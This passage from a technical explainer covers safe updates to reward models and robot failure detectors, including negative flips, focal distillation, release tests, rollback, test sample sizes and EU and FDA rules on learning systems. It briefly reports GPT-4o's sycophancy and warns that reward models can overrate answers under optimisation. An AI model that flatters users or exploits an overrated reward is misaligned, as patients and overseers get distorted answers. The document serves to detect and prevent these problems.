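On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, each of the five main updates turned between 25% and 29% of the old model's right answers into wrong ones. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, since the old models got only 28% to 42% of the questions right. A count of these flips therefore needs a baseline, such as the number of flips between two copies of the old version trained with different random seeds.

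Neither study tested reward models or failure detectors, but refitting these can also change which cases they get wrong. Developers can count these changes with little effort by running the old and new versions on the same labelled cases.

### Training an update to keep what worked

Developers can also reduce flips during training. Yan and colleagues' main method, focal distillation, adds a penalty when the new network's outputs differ from the old one's:

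extra penalty = (1 + 5c) · ½‖new outputs − old outputs‖²

The value of c is 1 if the old network classified the image correctly and 0 if it didn't, so the penalty for departing from a right answer is six times the penalty for departing from a wrong one. The table compares this with other ways of training the second network.

| Training method | Error rate | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.29% | 6.44% |
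| More weight on images the old network got right | 29.34% | 5.72% |
| Copying the old outputs on those images only | 31.52% | 5.25% |
| Copying the old outputs on all images equally | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Averaging 16 networks in both versions | 25.98% | 1.70% |

Focal distillation removed almost two thirds of the flips and raised the error rate by only 0.18 points. But when Yan and colleagues raised one weight in the formula from 5 to 20, the error rate rose to 33.55% and the flips to 6.94%, worse than with ordinary training. Averaging 16 networks did best but takes about 16 times the computation, which may make it too slow for a robot.

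Later work applies the idea to other kinds of update. *MUSCLE* (2024) trains a small add-on called a compatibility adapter to keep an updated language model closer to what its predecessor got right. *RAGFlip* (2026) describes a proposal by Schumann and colleagues to mix the weights of the old and new models. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) teaches a model to decline unanswerable questions and uses held-out cases to limit how many previously correct answers the model gives up.

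Focal distillation and a cap on flips both require developers to know which of the old version's answers were right. If people's preferences have changed, developers have to relabel the old comparisons first, or the training will preserve outdated judgements.

Developers could instead keep the old version running and send it the riskiest requests. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests in three tests, using differences between the two versions to estimate risk. This repaired 27% to 31% of the flips but lost some of the new version's improvements. Overall accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 percentage points. The support for relying on a fallback is weak because they chose the risk signals after seeing the results, and the one clear gain came from a test with only 17 flips.

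### What an update does to the people using the system

People learn where a system tends to be wrong, and an update can make that knowledge harmful. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a program's predictions about elderly patients. An update raises the program's accuracy from 95% to 98% but introduces errors on elderly patients, and the doctor still trusts those predictions.

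They tested the effect in a game with paid online workers. In each of 150 rounds, an AI system called Marvin judged whether an object was defective. The worker could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or compute the correct answer for no gain or loss. The researchers had assigned the correct labels at random, so workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves, but they could learn when Marvin was wrong, for example on blue squares.

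At round 75, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, Marvin kept making mistakes on the same kind of object. A second group got a compatible update, which narrowed the mistakes without adding new ones, for example from all blue squares to only small ones. The third group got an incompatible update, which introduced mistakes on objects that Marvin used to judge correctly.

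The compatible update improved the teams' scores, but with the incompatible one they scored lower than teams with no update. A simple calculation shows how large the loss could be for a hypothetical worker who has learned the old rule perfectly and keeps following it.

| Situation | Accepted answers that are right | Accepted answers that are wrong | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% of rounds | 0% | 3.2 cents |
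| Compatible update | 80% | 0% | 3.2 cents |
| Incompatible update, with only new mistakes | 65% | 15% | 0.2 cents |

The worker can earn more after either update, but only by learning the new rule. After the incompatible update, learning it means losing money on mistakes until the pattern becomes clear.

The game makes errors easier to learn than usual, and its penalty is four times its reward. An operator watching a robot gets less regular feedback and may never work out a simple rule for when errors occur. The experiment is good evidence that an update can hurt a team's performance even when accuracy improves, but it can't show how often this happens in a warehouse or hospital.

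Incompatible updates seem to be common. Bansal and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Every classifier ranked cases better after the update, but the second version got right between 40% and 76% of the cases that the first had got right. Adding a training penalty for new errors could raise this share, and the initial increases caused little loss of accuracy.

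Developers should tell operators which kinds of failure the detector now misses and what its new predictive value is, because a statement that it is "5% more accurate" doesn't help them decide when to trust it.

### A release test for a reward model

The six steps below would suit the assistant that explains hospital letters.

1. Freeze the new reward model and write down which results would stop the release. Developers who set the limits afterwards can easily talk themselves into accepting a poor result.
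2. Test both versions on recent human comparisons that neither has trained on. Report accuracy separately for the old policy's answers and the latest policy's answers, and list the negative flips. If accuracy is 78% on the first set and 60% on the second, an average of 69% hides the weakness that matters most.
3. Run a fixed set of safety comparisons, such as an explanation with the dosage against the same explanation without it. Read every flip, and block the release if any of them could endanger a patient.
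4. Score the same reference answers with both versions. If the scale has changed, reset the KL penalty and any cut-offs.
5. Train a trial policy briefly on the new reward model and save it at several distances from its starting point. People then compare its answers with the current policy's without knowing which is which.
6. Release the fully trained policy to a small share of users first, with the previous policy ready to take over.

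Training a trial policy is the most informative step because it produces the answers that the new reward model encourages. A reward model can pass the second and third steps and still overrate answers that nobody has written yet. If the reward keeps rising from one saved policy to the next while people's preference for the answers stalls or falls, the reward model may be overrating them.

A short trial can't rule out problems at greater distances, though. If quality would peak at 50 nats, a trial that stops at 20 won't show the decline. A cautious developer would end the full training run at the distance the trial covered, or repeat the human comparison before going further.

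The judges also need specific questions, such as whether an explanation leaves out a risk or flatters the patient. General approval wasn't enough to expose the sycophancy in GPT-4o.

### A release test for a failure detector

A detector needs a different test because it has to work on the new policy's runs from the first day.

1. Freeze the detector, its threshold and the limits it has to meet.
2. Record fresh runs of the new policy in every condition where the robot will work. Keep these runs out of refitting and threshold setting, and let them finish after an alarm wherever that is safe.
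3. Calculate the AUROC, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate for each condition. For the AUROC, use the same length of each run so that the detector gains nothing from long failures.
4. Run the old detector on the same recordings. List newly missed failures separately from new false alarms, since a missed spill and an unnecessary stop have very different costs.
5. Work out the predictive value from the new policy's failure rate, and give it to the operators.
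6. Run the new detector silently beside the old one. The old detector's alarms still reach the operator, while the new detector's alarms only go into a log.

Recordings are enough for the third and fourth steps. Jadhav and colleagues argue that replay is a fair test for a detector that only watches, because the detector receives the same features that the policy would have produced live. Replay can't show how operators respond to the alarms, or whether the software runs fast enough on the robot.

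Running the new detector silently alongside the old one tests it in real working conditions. But if the old detector can still stop the robot, no one learns whether the stopped runs would have failed. Engineers can therefore use the log to identify false alarms the new detector adds, but not those it avoids, unless they let the robot continue after a random share of the old detector's alarms, in settings where a failure would do little harm.

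The old detector may also be a poor safeguard after a change of task or policy, as the frozen detectors were in Jadhav and colleagues' real-robot tests. A person should therefore watch the robot during the silent period.

The steps have different kinds of support.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Testing on the latest policy's outputs | Experiments in which reward models and detectors did worse after the policy changed |
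| Counting negative flips | Experiments on image and language models, and a user study with an invented task |
| Training a trial policy | Overoptimisation experiments, mostly with simulated judges |
| Reporting each condition separately | Robot simulations in which false alarms were near the target overall but far above it in one condition |
| Resetting cut-offs and penalties | Arithmetic |
| Fixed safety cases, silent running and gradual release | Engineering judgement |

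No study has tested either sequence as a whole, so nobody knows how many bad updates it would stop.

### Going back to the previous version

A rollback has to restore everything that worked together. For a detector, this includes its weights, threshold and input scaling, as well as the version of the policy it was fitted on, because the old detector hasn't been tested with the new policy.

Restoring an assistant's old reward model does not change how the assistant behaves with users, because the habits it learned from the updated reward model are in the policy's weights. Developers also have to restore the old policy, and then decide which comparisons to remove before they train again.

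A detector that updates after every run has no single version to approve. Developers can test the update rule on past recordings and then regularly save copies of the detector's state. In Jadhav and colleagues' system, the state is 1.0 MB, so saving a copy after each of 1,000 runs takes only about 1 GB. After each update, the software could score a fixed set of recorded runs and restore the last good copy if the detector misses too many failures it used to catch. That set would need new recordings whenever the policy changes.

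Developers should decide beforehand what would trigger a rollback and practise carrying one out. Otherwise, they may spend the first hours of an incident arguing about whether the evidence is strong enough to justify it.

### How many runs a check needs

A perfect result on a small test says less than it seems to. If a detector misses a share m of failures, its chance of catching all n failures in a test is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is

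m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a detector misses none of 30 failing runs, m is 9.5%. A detector with that miss rate would still pass the test about once in 20 attempts. Dividing 3 by the number of failures gives m roughly.

| Miss rate to rule out | Failing runs needed, with no misses | Total runs if 40% fail | Total runs if 5% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | about 73 | about 580 |
| 5% or more | 59 | about 148 | about 1,180 |
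| 1% or more | 299 | about 748 | about 5,980 |

If the detector misses one failure, the first requirement rises from 29 failing runs to 46. The numbers apply to each condition separately, so a robot that works in four kinds of lighting needs four times as many runs. Checking a better policy takes more runs because failures are rarer. Developers can produce more failures by making the task harder, but the detector may be better or worse at recognising those failures than the ones that occur in normal work.

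Most detectors miss some failures, so a test usually has to estimate the detection rate. If a detector catches 24 of 30 failures, the measured rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 92%. A test with 30 failures therefore can't distinguish an 80% detector from a 70% one. If the detector catches 80 of 100 failures, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%.

Running both versions on the same failures helps, because only the cases where they disagree help compare them. In the earlier example, the new version fixed 15 misses and introduced ten. Twenty-five fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about 42% of the time, so the apparent improvement from 80 to 85 failures caught could easily be chance. Videos of the ten new misses are still worth watching, since a shared cause may be obvious.

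The same limits apply to human judgements of an assistant. If people compare 400 pairs of answers and prefer the trial policy's answer in 55%, the 95% interval is about 50% to 60%, which is barely enough to show an improvement. Reviewers need to search for rare harm separately. If 1.8% of conversations are harmful, they have to read 165 chosen at random to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful conversation. They would find such harm sooner by reading conversations with vulnerable users first.

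These calculations assume that the test runs are independent. Thirty failures with the same cup on the same table provide less evidence than 30 with different cups and tables.

### What the law asks of systems that keep learning

Article 15 of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets specific requirements for high-risk systems that continue to learn once they are on the market. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and take suitable measures against any loops that remain. A failure detector has such a loop if its alarms determine which outcomes it later learns from.

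Under Article 43, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows the system meets the Act's requirements. Changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the provider set them out in advance and included them in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

The Act's high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, according to the National Law Review's report *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Many reward models and detectors will fall outside the high-risk category.

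The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The manufacturer also has to set limits for the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules during learning in a way that could create a hazard. The machine has to log each safety software version installed after its sale and keep that record for five years.

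A detector falls under these rules only if it performs a safety function. One that stops a robot arm before it hits a person clearly does, but one that signals that the robot needs help with a dropped block may not. It is less clear whether a detector that engineers refit by hand between versions has self-evolving behaviour in the Regulation's sense.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers the most detailed model for approving updates in advance, although its guidance covers only medical devices and is not binding. The FDA published its final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled device software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A manufacturer submits the plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one, provided it follows the plan.

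The plan has three parts. The FDA doesn't regulate a robot's failure detector unless it belongs to a medical device, but a plan for one might look like this.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Refit the last layer and reset the threshold for new lighting |
| Modification protocol | Data, retraining, tests with pass criteria, and the procedure for releasing the update | Use 300 new labelled runs, keep 150 for testing, and reject the update if it misses more than 10% of failures |
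| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will control the risks | Fewer missed failures in dim light, but possible new misses in daylight, so test both |

Replacing the detector's whole network or using the detector on another kind of robot would fall outside this plan and need a new review. The protocol also covers how the manufacturer will tell users about an update. Such a plan should include the sample size because a detector could meet the example's pass criterion by chance. If 40% of the 150 test runs fail, there are 60 failures, and the detector could miss six of them and pass even if its true miss rate were close to 20%.
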